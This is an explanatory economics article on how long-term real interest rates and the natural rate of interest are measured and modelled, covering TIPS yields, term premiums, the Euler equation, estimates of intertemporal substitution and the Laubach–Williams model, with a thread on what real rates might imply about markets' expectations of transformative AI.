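# How Well Economists Can Explain Long-Term Real Interest Rates, and What Those Rates Can Say About AI

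## What are long-term real interest rates and the natural rate?

A real interest rate is an interest rate minus expected inflation. It measures the return lenders expect in terms of the goods and services they can buy. Long-term real rates apply to loans of roughly ten years or more, and economists usually measure them using government bonds. In rich countries, these rates fell for about four decades, then rose sharply after 2021. Many studies attribute much of the fall to a decline in the natural rate of interest, written r\* ("r-star"). This is the real short-term rate consistent with full employment and stable inflation. Economists can't observe it directly, and different methods give different estimates.

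Long-term real rates have lately drawn attention from people outside monetary economics. Some researchers use them to infer whether markets expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They reason that people who expect to be far richer soon, or to die, have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates today. Whether this inference works depends on what a long-term real rate contains.

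### Reading a real rate off the bond market

A nominal interest rate is the return on a loan measured in money. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 5% gets $105 back. If prices rise by 2% in that year, the $105 buys what about $102.94 bought at the start, so the real return is just under 3%. Economists nearly always just subtract inflation from the nominal rate, which gives 3% here and is close enough.

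But lenders have to decide before they know what inflation will be, so the rate that governs their decision uses the inflation they expect. A lender who charges 5% and expects 2% inflation agrees to a real rate of 3%, but earns about −1% if inflation turns out to be 6%. Ricardo Reis's *The Four R-stars* (2025) separates these two rates. The real return that American government bonds delivered was sharply negative for most of 2021–24, while the real yield that new buyers could expect was rising from 2022. Long historical series often mix the two. Rachel's *What Next for r\*?* (2025) charts ten-year real rates for six advanced economies back to 1975, subtracting forecasts of inflation from 1991 onward and actual inflation before that. Its rates for the 1970s therefore partly reflect inflation that lenders did not expect.

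Since 1997, the United States has had a more direct measure of real interest rates, the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). According to TreasuryDirect, the US Treasury's website, the principal of these government bonds follows the consumer price index, and they pay interest every six months at a fixed rate on the adjusted principal. If a $1,000 bond has a 3% rate and inflation is 2% over a year, its principal rises to $1,020, and a full year's interest on that is $30.60 instead of $30. Because the payments keep up with prices, the yield on a TIPS (the yearly return buyers lock in by paying today's price and holding to maturity) is a real yield.

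If an ordinary bond yields 5% and a TIPS of the same maturity yields 3%, the 2-point gap is breakeven inflation, the inflation rate at which the two bonds pay the same. *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields*, from the investment firm DoubleLine, gives a nominal yield of 5.17% and a real yield of 2.97% for thirty-year US bonds in August 2026, so breakeven inflation was about 2.2%. That is only roughly the market's inflation forecast, for reasons discussed below.

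Yields on bonds of different maturities also imply interest rates for future periods. If the ten-year real yield is 2% and the twenty-year real yield is 3%, then investing for twenty years at 3% must return the same as investing for ten years at 2% and the next ten at about 4%. That 4% is the forward rate for the ten years that start ten years from now. People use forward rates to look past the current business cycle, because today's monetary policy should have little effect on rates in the late 2030s. Some economists use this ten-year forward rate, calculated from TIPS yields, as a direct proxy for the natural rate, according to Kevin Kliesen's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (St. Louis Fed, 2026). (The FOMC is the committee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that sets short-term interest rates.) Changes in all these rates are often small, so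 traders measure them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A move from 2.00% to 2.25% is 25 basis points.

### What a long real yield contains

An investor with money to put away for ten years can buy a ten-year bond, or lend for a short period and keep renewing the loan. If nobody minded risk, the bond would pay what people expected the string of short loans to pay. People do mind. When real rates go up by one point, the price of an existing ten-year bond drops by something like 8%, and investors usually want compensation for exposure to that. The compensation is the term premium. Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, a Federal Reserve note, write the split as two equations:

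real yield = average expected real short rate + real term premium

TIPS yield = real yield + TIPS liquidity premium

The term premium can fall to zero or below. Covitz and Engstrom (2026), in *Why Have Far-Forward Nominal Treasury Rates Increased So Much…?*, attribute this to the kind of recession investors fear. If a recession comes from weak demand, the central bank cuts rates and long bonds gain value when other investments are doing badly. Investors will accept a lower yield for that insurance. If the recession comes from a supply shock that also raises inflation, the central bank may have to raise real rates during the recession, and long bonds lose value along with other investments.

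The liquidity premium in the second equation exists because TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds. D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2018), in an earlier paper also titled *Tips from TIPS*, estimated that TIPS yields exceeded true real yields by as much as 100 basis points when TIPS were new, and by up to 300 during the financial crisis of 2007–08. The ten-year TIPS yield hit 2.89% in November 2008, which as of March 2026 was still the highest value on the market-data page *10 Year Real Interest Rate*. If the liquidity premium was anywhere near its maximum that month, it made up most of that yield, and the true real yield was close to zero. The premium also distorts breakeven inflation, which in Kim and colleagues' decomposition equals expected inflation, plus a premium for inflation risk, minus the TIPS liquidity premium.

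The convenience yield, by contrast, lowers the yield on government bonds. It is the return that investors give up because these bonds are safe and easy to sell, and it lets the government borrow at a lower rate than an equally long private loan with no default risk would pay. An economist who starts from short-term private lending rates subtracts the convenience yield to get the bond's yield. But demand for safe assets also lowers the rates on short-term government debt, so an economist who starts from those rates has already counted part of it.

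The table splits a ten-year TIPS yield of 3% in three made-up ways, in percentage points.

| Component | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected real short rate | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Real term premium | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| TIPS liquidity premium | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Convenience yield | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| **TIPS yield** | **3.0** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

If investors expect the central bank to keep the short rate near its natural level on average over the ten years, the first row is their estimate of the natural rate. But they may instead expect years of tight or loose policy. A central bank holding the real short rate at 1.5% would be stimulating the economy in case A and restraining it in case B, even though the bond yield is the same in both. Someone looking for signs of expected growth would find them in case C but very little in case B.

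Economists estimate such splits by fitting models to the whole set of yields, and the models disagree. On 19 November 2026 the ten-year nominal Treasury yield was 5.04%. The San Francisco Fed's daily series, *Treasury Yield Premiums*, attributes 3.72 points of that to expected short rates and 1.31 to the term premium (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The Federal Reserve Board's estimate of the term premium, published in FRED's *Term Premium on a 10 Year Zero Coupon Bond*, was 0.87 on 6 November. The San Francisco estimate was already 1.30 on 28 October, so the difference in dates explains almost none of the gap. Both estimates come from three-factor models of the same bonds, built within the Federal Reserve, yet they differ by about 0.4 points on a quantity of roughly one point. With a 5% yield and 2% expected inflation, that difference alone moves the implied real short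 rate from about 1.7% to about 2.1%.

### The natural rate since Wicksell

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell introduced the natural rate in an 1898 paper, which the St. Louis Fed (2005) recommended as one of the clearest expositions of the idea. His later book, *Interest and Prices*, first explains the rate using an economy where people lend goods instead of money. Entrepreneurs borrow consumption goods from capitalists, use them to pay workers and landlords, and repay the loans in goods at the end of the year. The natural rate is the interest rate that competition sets on these loans. The interest cannot exceed what remains of the product after wages and rents.

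If banks lend money at the natural rate, the use of money doesn't change the underlying transactions, and nothing pushes the general price level up or down. If they lend below it, entrepreneurs make a surplus profit, expand, and bid against each other for labour and materials, so prices go up. The higher prices restore borrowers' margins while loans stay cheap, and the bidding starts again. Wicksell (1907), in *The Influence of the Rate of Interest on Prices*, concluded that if the leading banks held their rate one point below its ordinary level for some years, all prices would "rise and rise and rise without any limit whatever". *Interest and Prices* compares relative prices to a pendulum, which swings back after a push, and the general price level to a cylinder on a flat surface, which rolls for as long as the force lasts and stays where it stops.

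Wicksell thought the natural rate "constantly fluctuates" with the efficiency of production and the supply of capital, labour and land. A market rate is therefore high or low only in relation to the natural rate. A central bank can raise rates and still feed inflation if the natural rate has risen faster.

Modern definitions keep the same logic and add employment. *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (Cúrdia, 2026) defines the natural rate as the inflation-adjusted rate consistent with the economy operating at full capacity. The problem with such definitions is that they describe a situation that may not currently exist. Kliesen quotes the Harvard economist John H. Williams, who complained of the natural rate in 1931 that "like faith, it is seen by its works", meaning that the bank is assumed to have found the rate if prices hold steady and to have missed it if they don't.

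The definition also leaves open when the economy is to be at full capacity, and estimates of the natural rate depend heavily on that choice. The short-run natural rate is the one that would balance the economy this quarter, given all of this quarter's shocks, so it is very volatile. The long-run natural rate is the one that would prevail once temporary pressures have faded. It is steadier but of limited help in setting policy next month. Cúrdia's medium-run version averages projections of the short-run rate, with most of the weight on the next five years. It fell by nearly 5 percentage points in the first year of the 2008 crisis and by nearly 4 in the pandemic. The best-known long-run estimate, which descends from work by Thomas Laubach and John C. Williams, hardly responded to the pandemic. These estimates don't conflict, because they measure the natural rate over different horizons. For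 this reason, Obstfeld (2023), in *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates*, warns that estimates of the long-run rate may be a poor guide to the rate that suits monetary policy now.

The longer horizons matter most for a ten- or thirty-year bond. Rachel uses a medium-to-long-run safe rate that excludes the effects of the business cycle but moves when the structure of the economy changes. On the standard view, only structural factors such as productivity growth and demographics can move such a rate. Nuño argues in *Three Theories of Natural Rate Dynamics* that government debt, the central bank's inflation target and persistent supply shocks such as tariffs or wars can also move it.

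Horizon is not the end of the ambiguity. Reis argues that economists have been hunting four different animals under one name:

- the expected return on productive investment, *m*, which balances saving and investment;
- the expected real yield on government bonds, *y*;
- the return that savers end up with after inflation has done what it does, *ρ*;
- the policy rate at which inflation stays on target, *i*.

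In textbook models the four are constant or move together, but in American data they did not. Between 1995 and 2019, *y* fell by 2 to 3 percentage points while *m* was essentially flat. The policy rate fell by about 6 points up to 2015 and then rose by 2. Reis uses the gap between *m* and *y* to measure the convenience yield, defined broadly to include compensation for the greater risk of private investment. The natural rate therefore fell over that period if it is measured by the return on government bonds, but not if it is measured by the return on capital. Anyone arguing from expected growth to interest rates has to specify which of the two they mean.

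### The path since 1980

In the early and middle 1980s, the ten-year US Treasury yield exceeded forecasters' expected inflation by more than 5 percentage points. Real yields then drifted down, with interruptions, through the 2010s. The ten-year TIPS yield reached its low of −1.07% in August 2021, when buyers who held to maturity were certain to lose purchasing power. Real yields also fell in the other large advanced economies, which is one reason to look for international causes. They have since risen quickly. Rachel notes that since the inflation that followed the pandemic, long real rates have often risen by as much as central banks' short-term rates, which one would not expect if investors saw the tightening as temporary. Real yields kept rising in 2026, and Chinn (2026) pointed out in *Is It Real?* that they accounted for most of that year's increase in the ten-year Treasury yield. By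 October, the Cleveland Fed's model-based ten-year real rate, published in FRED's *10-Year Real Interest Rate*, had reached 2.47%.

The path of long-term real rates is hard to explain because an explanation is nearly always about one component of the rate, and only the total can be observed. Slower growth or longer retirements would affect expected short rates, fear of deficits would mostly affect the term premium, and foreign demand for safe assets would affect the convenience yield. Durham (2023), in *What Do TIPS Say about Real Interest Rates and Required Returns?*, split TIPS yields from July 1999 to September 2022 and found that the equilibrium real rate had fallen only modestly, while the premium investors required had fallen much more. Covitz and Engstrom similarly attribute the recent rise in distant forward rates almost entirely to the real risk premium. If both findings are right,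 the natural rate has moved much less than bond yields in both directions. But Covitz and Engstrom's conclusion depends on estimates of the expected short rate that they call imperfect, and the available estimates differ widely. In Kliesen's comparison for the fourth quarter of 2025, the forward TIPS yield gave a natural rate of a little over 3%, and the Holston–Laubach–Williams model gave a little under 1%.

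## What should determine real interest rates in theory?

Theory deals mostly with one part of a long-term real yield, the short-term real rates that investors expect over the life of the bond. Economists usually start by treating the real rate as the rate that balances saving and investment. They then use a condition called the Euler equation to work out how much households want to save, given how rich they expect to be and whether they expect to survive.

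### Saving and investment

Households that spend less than they earn supply funds, and firms that build factories or houses borrow them. When the real rate rises, fewer projects earn enough to repay the loan, so firms want to borrow less. Savers get a better return and, on the simplest account, save more. The rate settles where the amount saved equals the amount firms want to borrow. If money crosses borders easily, saving and investment have to match across the world rather than within each country.

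Suppose that at a real rate of r percent, people want to save 18 + r percent of national income and firms want to invest 24 − 2r percent. These are equal at r = 2, where saving and investment are both 20% of income. If people then save 3 percentage points more of their income at every rate, the rate falls to 1% and investment rises to 22%. If firms instead want to invest 3 points less at every rate, the rate also falls to 1%, but investment drops to 19%. Economists can't tell from the rate alone which of these happened, so they also look at how much firms invest.

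The real interest rate falls when desired saving rises or desired investment falls. People want to save more when they expect longer retirements or worry more about losing income. Desired saving also rises when more of the national income goes to the rich, who save a larger share of it. Firms want to invest less when the workforce or its productivity grows more slowly, because they then need less new capital. Cheaper machines can also reduce the amount firms need to borrow, unless firms respond by buying many more of them. Government deficits raise the real rate because they use up private saving. Faster expected growth also raises it, because people who expect to be richer save less now and firms that expect more customers invest more.

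Savers may not respond to the rate as the simple account assumes. A higher rate makes each dollar saved worth more later, which is a reason to save more, but it also lets someone saving towards a fixed sum reach it by saving less. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which measures how many points faster people let their consumption grow when the real rate is one point higher. Roulleau-Pasdeloup (2026), in *The Response of Consumption to Interest Rates with Borrowing Constraints*, shows that when the EIS is below one, a permanent rise in the rate can make sufficiently wealthy households consume more. In the made-up economy above, if people save 20% of income whatever the rate is, the same 3-point increase in desired saving lowers the rate from 2% to 0.5%, rather than to 1%.

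### Deriving the Euler equation

Suppose a household consumes C₀ this year and will consume C₁ next year, but doesn't yet know C₁. Suppose also that when it consumes C in a year, one extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ) to it. The risk aversion coefficient γ sets how fast this value falls as the household consumes more. With γ = 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit, and with γ = 2 it cuts the value to a quarter.

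Now let the household give up one unit this year and lend it at the real rate r. This costs it C₀^(−γ). Next year it gets back e^r units (the rate compounds continuously, which keeps the algebra short), each worth C₁^(−γ). It discounts that gain by e^(−ρ) because it is impatient, and by e^(−m) because it may not survive, where m is the yearly chance of death or extinction. (Reis uses the letters ρ and m for other things.) If the gain exceeded the cost, the household would lend more, and if it fell short, the household would lend less. So at the best plan they are equal:

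C₀^(−γ) = e^(r − ρ − m) × E[C₁^(−γ)]

Here E means the average over all the futures in which the household survives. Dividing both sides by C₀^(−γ) gives the Euler equation:

1 = e^(r − ρ − m) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

To get a formula for r, assume that the logarithm of consumption growth, ln(C₁/C₀), follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation σ. The average of (C₁/C₀)^(−γ) is then e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

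r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + m

With ρ = 1%, g = 2%, σ = 2% and no risk of death, γ = 1 gives a real interest rate of 1 + 2 − 0.02, or about 3.0%. Raising γ to 2 gives 1 + 4 − 0.08, or about 4.9%, because the household wants more strongly to borrow against a richer future.

The σ term reflects precautionary saving. If γ = 2 and consumption is equally likely to rise or fall by 10%, an extra unit will be worth 1.23 times what it is worth today after a fall and 0.83 times after a rise, an average of 1.03. Uncertainty therefore makes savings more valuable, which lowers the rate. The effect is tiny when national consumption is as steady as in the example, but the bell curve leaves out rare disasters. If γ = 2, a 1% yearly chance of losing 40% of consumption lowers the rate by about 1.8 percentage points, provided that bonds still pay out afterwards. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by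 one point.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, draw this distinction using the stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state. It is high in a depression, when people are poor, and zero if nobody is left to consume or everyone already has all they could want. A safe bond's price is the average of this factor over all possible futures, so its yield falls when the average rises. However, a change in one yield can't show which term of the formula changed. With γ = 2, the same small fall in yields can mean that expected growth is 0.049 points lower or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome is 0.098 points lower.

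For a ten-year bond, g is roughly the average growth rate over the ten years. A boom that people expect to start in year eleven would not change the ten-year yield, but it would raise the forward rate for the years after the first ten.

The Euler equation doesn't show whether real rates drive consumption growth or the reverse. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that the sign of the relationship between real rates and growth depends on the horizon. When a central bank pushes the real rate above its natural level, households cut their spending at once, and the economy slows. Consumption then grows faster from the lower level, so the Euler equation can still hold in a recession. Over longer periods, prices and wages adjust, and expected growth drives the rate.

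### The risk-free rate puzzle

The formula gives rates well above those usually observed. *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle* (Weil, 1989) uses American data for 1889–1978, in which safe assets returned 0.75% a year after inflation and shares returned 6.95%. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott had shown in 1985 that a standard model can't produce both numbers. National consumption fluctuates little, so people must be extremely averse to risk, which means a high γ, to demand an extra 6.2 points for holding shares. But γ also multiplies g, so the predicted safe rate becomes very high.

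One could object that this is an accident of the algebra, because γ is doing two jobs. It measures dislike of risk, and it also measures dislike of consuming different amounts in different years. In the standard model the EIS has to be 1/γ. Weil used preferences that drop this restriction, usually called Epstein–Zin or recursive preferences. If ψ is the EIS and each year's growth is independent of the last, the formula becomes

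r = ρ + g/ψ − ½[γ + (γ − 1)/ψ]σ² + m

which turns back into the earlier one when ψ = 1/γ. Expected growth now works through ψ, and γ matters only for precaution. The table gives some of Weil's results for households that discount the future by about 2% a year.

| Risk aversion γ | EIS | Predicted safe rate (%) | Predicted extra return on shares (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 0.12 |
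| 5 | 0.2 | 9.56 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 15.01 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 21.08 | 0.47 |
| *Observed, 1889–1978* | | *0.75* | *6.20* |

Weil thought the fourth row was the realistic one, because the evidence at the time suggested modest risk aversion and great reluctance to shift consumption over time. Separating these two preferences therefore made the problem worse. The model could match both returns almost exactly, but only with γ at about 45. Letting households prefer future to present consumption also lowers the rate, but Weil dismissed this as "a computer's solution of the risk-free rate puzzle".

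The gap between the formula and the market rate is smaller in 2026. The model-based ten-year real rate for October was 2.47%, which is half a percentage point below the rate the formula gives for γ = 1 and about half the rate it gives for γ = 2. Even that 2.47% includes a term premium, which the formula leaves out.

### Uninsured incomes and overlapping generations

Weil expected the answer to come from risks that people can't insure against, such as losing a job or a business. These risks average out in national consumption, so the national figure understates the volatility households face. If a household's consumption has a volatility of 10% instead of the national 2%, then with γ = 2 the precaution term grows from 0.08 points to 2, and the predicted rate drops from 4.9% to 3.0%. A volatility of 14% brings it down to about 1.1%. Fairly ordinary personal risks can therefore close much of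 the gap without an unusual value of γ.

Borrowing limits and personal risk don't necessarily change how the rate responds to growth. When households can't borrow freely, the person who most wants to save sets the rate, since everyone else would rather borrow and can't. Chow and colleagues cite a model by Iván Werning in which personal risk doesn't vary with the state of the economy. The rate is then lower by a constant amount, and one more point of growth still adds 1/ψ points to it. If the saver's income moves more or less than national income, the response to growth changes too. Chow and colleagues conclude that faster growth still raises the rate, other things equal.

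But faster growth may not raise interest rates if the gains go to people who are not the marginal savers. The g in the formula is the expected consumption growth of the marginal savers, the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds, and national growth only approximates it. In the model that Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe rate still falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that such a result can arise when the gains go to households that own risky assets, while the marginal savers expect to consume less.

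Overlapping generations bring in population. In the models above, one family lives for ever and saves on behalf of its descendants, and only consumption per person matters. Suppose instead that people work when young, save for retirement, and leave nothing to their children. Assume log utility (γ = 1), so that workers save a fixed share s of their wages, and suppose that capital wears out within a generation. If capital earns a share α of output Y and workers get the rest, workers' saving is s(1 − α)Y, and this becomes the capital stock of the next generation. Capital then earns αY′, where Y′ is the next generation's output. The gross return on saving over a generation is therefore

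αY′ / [s(1 − α)Y]

which is a constant times the growth of total output. One point less population growth lowers the yearly rate by about a point, just as one point less productivity growth does. Longer retirements lower the rate through s. If workers raise their saving from 20% of wages to 22%, the return falls by about 0.3 points a year over a thirty-year generation. The version in Chow and colleagues also has a growth coefficient of exactly one, because log utility fixes the EIS at one.

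All these models assume that people value an extra dollar less once they are richer, but this assumption can fail. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less, so it doesn't change the rate. Growth also doesn't change the rate if new goods keep arriving that people value as much as they valued the old ones when they were poor. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions but expect growth to have some effect on rates unless people care only about relative consumption. A higher risk of extinction raises the rate even in these cases.

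### How willing are people to shift consumption over time?

Each additional percentage point of expected growth adds 1/ψ points to the rate, so the predicted effect of growth depends on the EIS, ψ, whose size economists have disputed for decades. *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, 2015) collects 2,735 estimates from 169 published studies and finds that researchers too often leave out negative and insignificant results, which raises the average estimate by about 0.5. After correction for this bias, the estimates from national data average zero. Taken literally, an EIS of zero means that no finite interest rate could persuade people to accept uneven consumption, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

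Studies of individual households usually give higher estimates. One exception is *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues, 2018), which finds an elasticity of 0.1. It uses the fact that British mortgage rates jump when a loan exceeds certain percentages of the home's value. Many borrowers take a loan just under the threshold, giving up some money now to pay less interest later. How many do so, and how much less they borrow as a result, shows how willing they are to shift consumption over time. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) also estimates 0.1, from how consumption responds to oil-price shocks.

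At the other end, *Tax News and Intertemporal Substitution* (Holm, Jamilov and colleagues, 2026) studied how Norwegian business owners responded when the government announced in 2004 that it would tax dividends at 28% from 2006. The tax gave owners a reason to spend less, because it made them poorer, but also a reason to spend early, because spending would be more expensive once it took effect. In an earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution using Dividend Tax News* (2024), owners who had been receiving dividends spent around 6% more in 2004 than owners who had not, and later roughly 8% less. That pattern requires an EIS above one.

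Several other studies fall between these. Vissing-Jorgensen, in *Limited Asset Market Participation and the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, separated American households by the assets they own. Engelhardt and Kumar (2008), in *The Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, used participation in workplace pension plans. Marencak and Nghiem (2024), in *Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution in the Euro Area*, used consumers' stated expectations. Calvet, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences*, used the wealth and portfolios of Swedish households.

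| Study | Group | EIS | Points on the real rate per extra point of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and colleagues | UK mortgage borrowers | 0.1 | 10 |
| Vissing-Jorgensen | US stockholders | 0.3–0.4 | 2.5–3.3 |
| Calvet and colleagues | Swedish households with risky assets (median) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Engelhardt and Kumar | US households eligible for a workplace pension plan | 0.74 (0.37–1.21) | 1.4 (0.8–2.7) |
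| Marencak and Nghiem | Euro-area consumers | 0.7–0.8 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Vissing-Jorgensen | US bondholders | 0.8–1 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Holm and colleagues | Norwegian business owners | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The Swedish study also shows how misleading a single γ can be. It estimates typical risk aversion at about 7.5. In the standard model, that would mean an EIS of 0.13, so each point of growth would add 7.5 points to the interest rate. The study's estimate of the median household's EIS implies 1.4 points instead. Across households, the correlation between risk aversion and the EIS was only −0.09, whereas in the standard model each is the reciprocal of the other.

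The relevant preferences for bond yields are those of people who hold financial assets. Havranek, Irsova and Rusnak found larger estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution in rich countries and in countries where more people own shares, and Vissing-Jorgensen's estimate for bondholders fits the question best. These results suggest that a one-point rise in expected growth raises real rates by around one or one and a half points. An effect of ten points is hard to believe, because a one-point change in expected growth would then move real rates by more than they fell between the 1980s and 2021.

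Households may also respond weakly to interest rates because they pay little attention to them, whatever their preferences. Crawley and Gamber (2026), in *Household Consumption Does Not Respond Directly to Interest Rates*, studied ten kinds of economic shock and found no direct response of household spending at any horizon. Their model assumes log utility, which means an EIS of one, and it fits the data only if households almost never update their beliefs about interest rates. If that is right, low estimates of the EIS partly reflect inattention, and using their inverse exaggerates the effect of growth on rates. If households also ignored future growth, they would not save less because of it, and the rate would depend on whether professional investors did.

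Researchers who apply the formula to AI have picked values from the middle of this range. Chow and colleagues use a benchmark γ of 1. *GATE* (2025), a growth model of AI automation, uses about 1.5, and Andrews and Farboodi use 2. At those values, ten extra percentage points of expected growth would add 10, 15 or 20 points to the real rate.

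## How do economists estimate the natural rate?

Economists usually infer the natural rate from something observable that it ought to affect, such as output, inflation, bond prices or professional forecasts. Each method needs an assumption about how the natural rate affects what is observed, and that assumption limits what the method can find. Economists rarely calculate the rate directly by putting a growth forecast and assumed household preferences into the Euler equation, because the answer changes by several percentage points with the value they choose for the EIS.

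### The Laubach–Williams model

The best-known method applies Wicksell's reasoning to data on output and inflation. If the Federal Reserve has held the real short rate at 3% for years while output stayed near its potential and inflation was stable, the natural rate must be about 3%. *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (Laubach and Williams, 2001; journal version 2003) turned this idea into a statistical model. The trend of the real rate alone would understate the natural rate in the 1960s and 1970s, when rising inflation showed that rates were too low, and overstate it in the early 1980s, when the Fed was holding rates up to bring inflation down.

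*Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (Holston, Laubach and Williams, 2016) simplified the model and applied it to Canada, the euro area and the United Kingdom as well. *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19* (Holston, Laubach and Williams, 2023) then adapted it to the pandemic. The New York Fed updates the estimates every quarter on its web page *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*.

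The model has two equations for things that economists can observe. The output gap ỹ is the percentage by which GDP exceeds potential output, the level consistent with stable inflation. The real rate r is the Fed's policy rate minus average inflation over the past four quarters. Then

ỹₜ = a₁ỹₜ₋₁ + a₂ỹₜ₋₂ + (aᵣ/2)[(rₜ₋₁ − r\*ₜ₋₁) + (rₜ₋₂ − r\*ₜ₋₂)] + shock

πₜ = bπₜ₋₁ + (1 − b)(average of πₜ₋₂, πₜ₋₃ and πₜ₋₄) + kỹₜ₋₁ + shock

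In the 2023 estimates for the United States, aᵣ is −0.079, and a₁ and a₂ sum to 0.936. Holding the real rate one point above the natural rate therefore takes about 0.08% off output each quarter. Most of each quarter's gap carries over to the next, so the shortfall would grow to about 1.2% if the Fed kept the rate there. The coefficient k is 0.073, so a gap of −1% takes about 0.07 points off inflation each quarter. The weights on past inflation sum to one, so inflation has no normal level to return to and keeps drifting as long as the gap stays open.

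The other equations describe what nobody can observe: potential output y\*, its trend growth rate g, and an "other factor" z.

y\*ₜ = y\*ₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₁ + shock

gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + shock

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + shock

r\*ₜ = c·gₜ + zₜ

Trend growth and z are random walks, meaning each quarter's value is the previous quarter's plus an unpredictable change, with no tendency to return to an earlier level. The last equation is a version of the Euler equation in which c replaces 1/ψ and z stands for everything else that might move the natural rate, including impatience, precautionary saving, government deficits and demand for safe assets.

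Laubach and Williams estimated c at close to one. In 2016, Holston and colleagues set it to one because the data could not identify it precisely. In 2023 they estimated it and got 1.13 for the United States, 1.11 for Canada and 0.95 for the euro area. These estimates are in or near the range of 1 to 1.5 suggested by studies of asset holders, but they are weaker evidence than they look because, as Laubach and Williams warned, an apparent link between growth and the natural rate can arise by chance when both g and z drift.

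The model's US estimate of the natural rate fell from 3.6% in 1990 to 0.8% in 2022, while its estimate of trend growth fell from 3.3% to 1.8%. With c at 1.13, slower growth explains about 1.7 points of the 2.8-point fall. The remaining 1.1 points are assigned to z, which combines all influences other than trend growth. If deficits kept spending strong for years at a given real rate, z would rise, but the model would not show that deficits were the cause.

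The method doesn't use bond yields, so term premiums cannot distort the result directly. Laubach and Williams considered using a long-term rate in the output equation but decided against it, partly because they would also have had to estimate a changing term premium. They assume that the real short rate affects output with the same strength throughout the sample, which now starts in 1961. The method fails where that link is weak. If aᵣ were zero, the natural rate would have no effect on output, so it could not be estimated from output data. In Britain, the estimated link became so weak once the sample included the pandemic years that Holston and colleagues stopped producing a British estimate.

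### What one quarter of data does to the estimate

To track y\*, g and z, the model uses the Kalman filter, a standard procedure for following a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Each quarter it predicts GDP and inflation from the existing estimates, compares the predictions with the data, and corrects the estimates:

new estimate = predicted value + gain × (actual data − predicted data)

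The gain depends on how much of a typical surprise comes from each hidden quantity. Suppose GDP comes in 1% above the prediction. The table divides that surprise among its possible sources, in proportion to the square of each source's typical effect. This rough calculation uses the 2023 US estimates and takes the model's average standard errors as the uncertainty before the new figure arrives. It also treats the errors as independent, while the real filter accounts for how they are related.

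| Possible source | Typical effect on GDP in the quarter (%) | Part of a 1% surprise |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump in potential output | 0.50 | 0.507 |
| Temporary demand shock | 0.45 | 0.415 |
| Trend growth higher than estimated | 0.15 | 0.043 |
| Potential output already higher than estimated | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| z higher than estimated | 0.08 | 0.014 |

Only the rows for trend growth and z affect the natural rate, and together they account for less than 6% of the surprise. But one extra point of z adds just 0.079% to GDP in a quarter, so z has to rise by about 0.17 points to account for its small share. One extra point of annual trend growth adds about 0.34% (0.25% directly and 0.09% through the natural rate), so trend growth rises by about 0.13 points. The estimate of the natural rate therefore rises by 1.13 × 0.13 + 0.17, or about 0.3 points.

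A single quarter of unexpectedly strong GDP thus raises the estimate noticeably, even though more than 90% of the surprise probably had nothing to do with the natural rate. Most of that revision disappears if GDP then falls short of the prediction, but the estimate keeps rising if GDP continues to beat it. Laubach and Williams calculated that their filter removed nearly 10% of any error each quarter, so halving an error takes more than a year and a half. The model can also re-estimate each past quarter using later data. Economists call these revised estimates smoothed or two-sided, and they call estimates that use only data up to that quarter filtered or one-sided.

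Inflation surprises affect estimates of the natural rate mainly through potential output. If inflation is lower than predicted, the output gap was probably smaller than estimated and potential output higher. This matters when productivity is booming. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a current dispute in which some economists expect AI to raise the natural rate, while Fed Chair Kevin Warsh and Stephen Miran contend that AI lowers production costs and inflation regardless of demand.

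In the late 1990s, for example, core inflation was falling, so the main version of the 2001 model put output below potential and the natural rate at 3.1% by the end of 2000. When Laubach and Williams also used data on hours worked to judge whether the economy was overheating, they estimated that output was above potential and the natural rate was 4.0%.

### Slow trends and the pile-up problem

Before running the filter, economists have to decide how much trend growth and z typically change in a quarter. They would normally use maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable. When Laubach and Williams tried this, both estimates were exactly zero. Taken at face value, that means neither trend growth nor z had changed in forty years.

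Statisticians call this the pile-up problem, because the estimates pile up at zero. A typical change in US trend growth is about 0.15 percentage points at an annual rate, which alters a quarter's GDP by less than 0.04%. The temporary shocks to GDP are more than ten times as large. A slowly drifting trend therefore looks almost the same in the data as one with no drift, and the estimated drift is often zero even when the trend moves.

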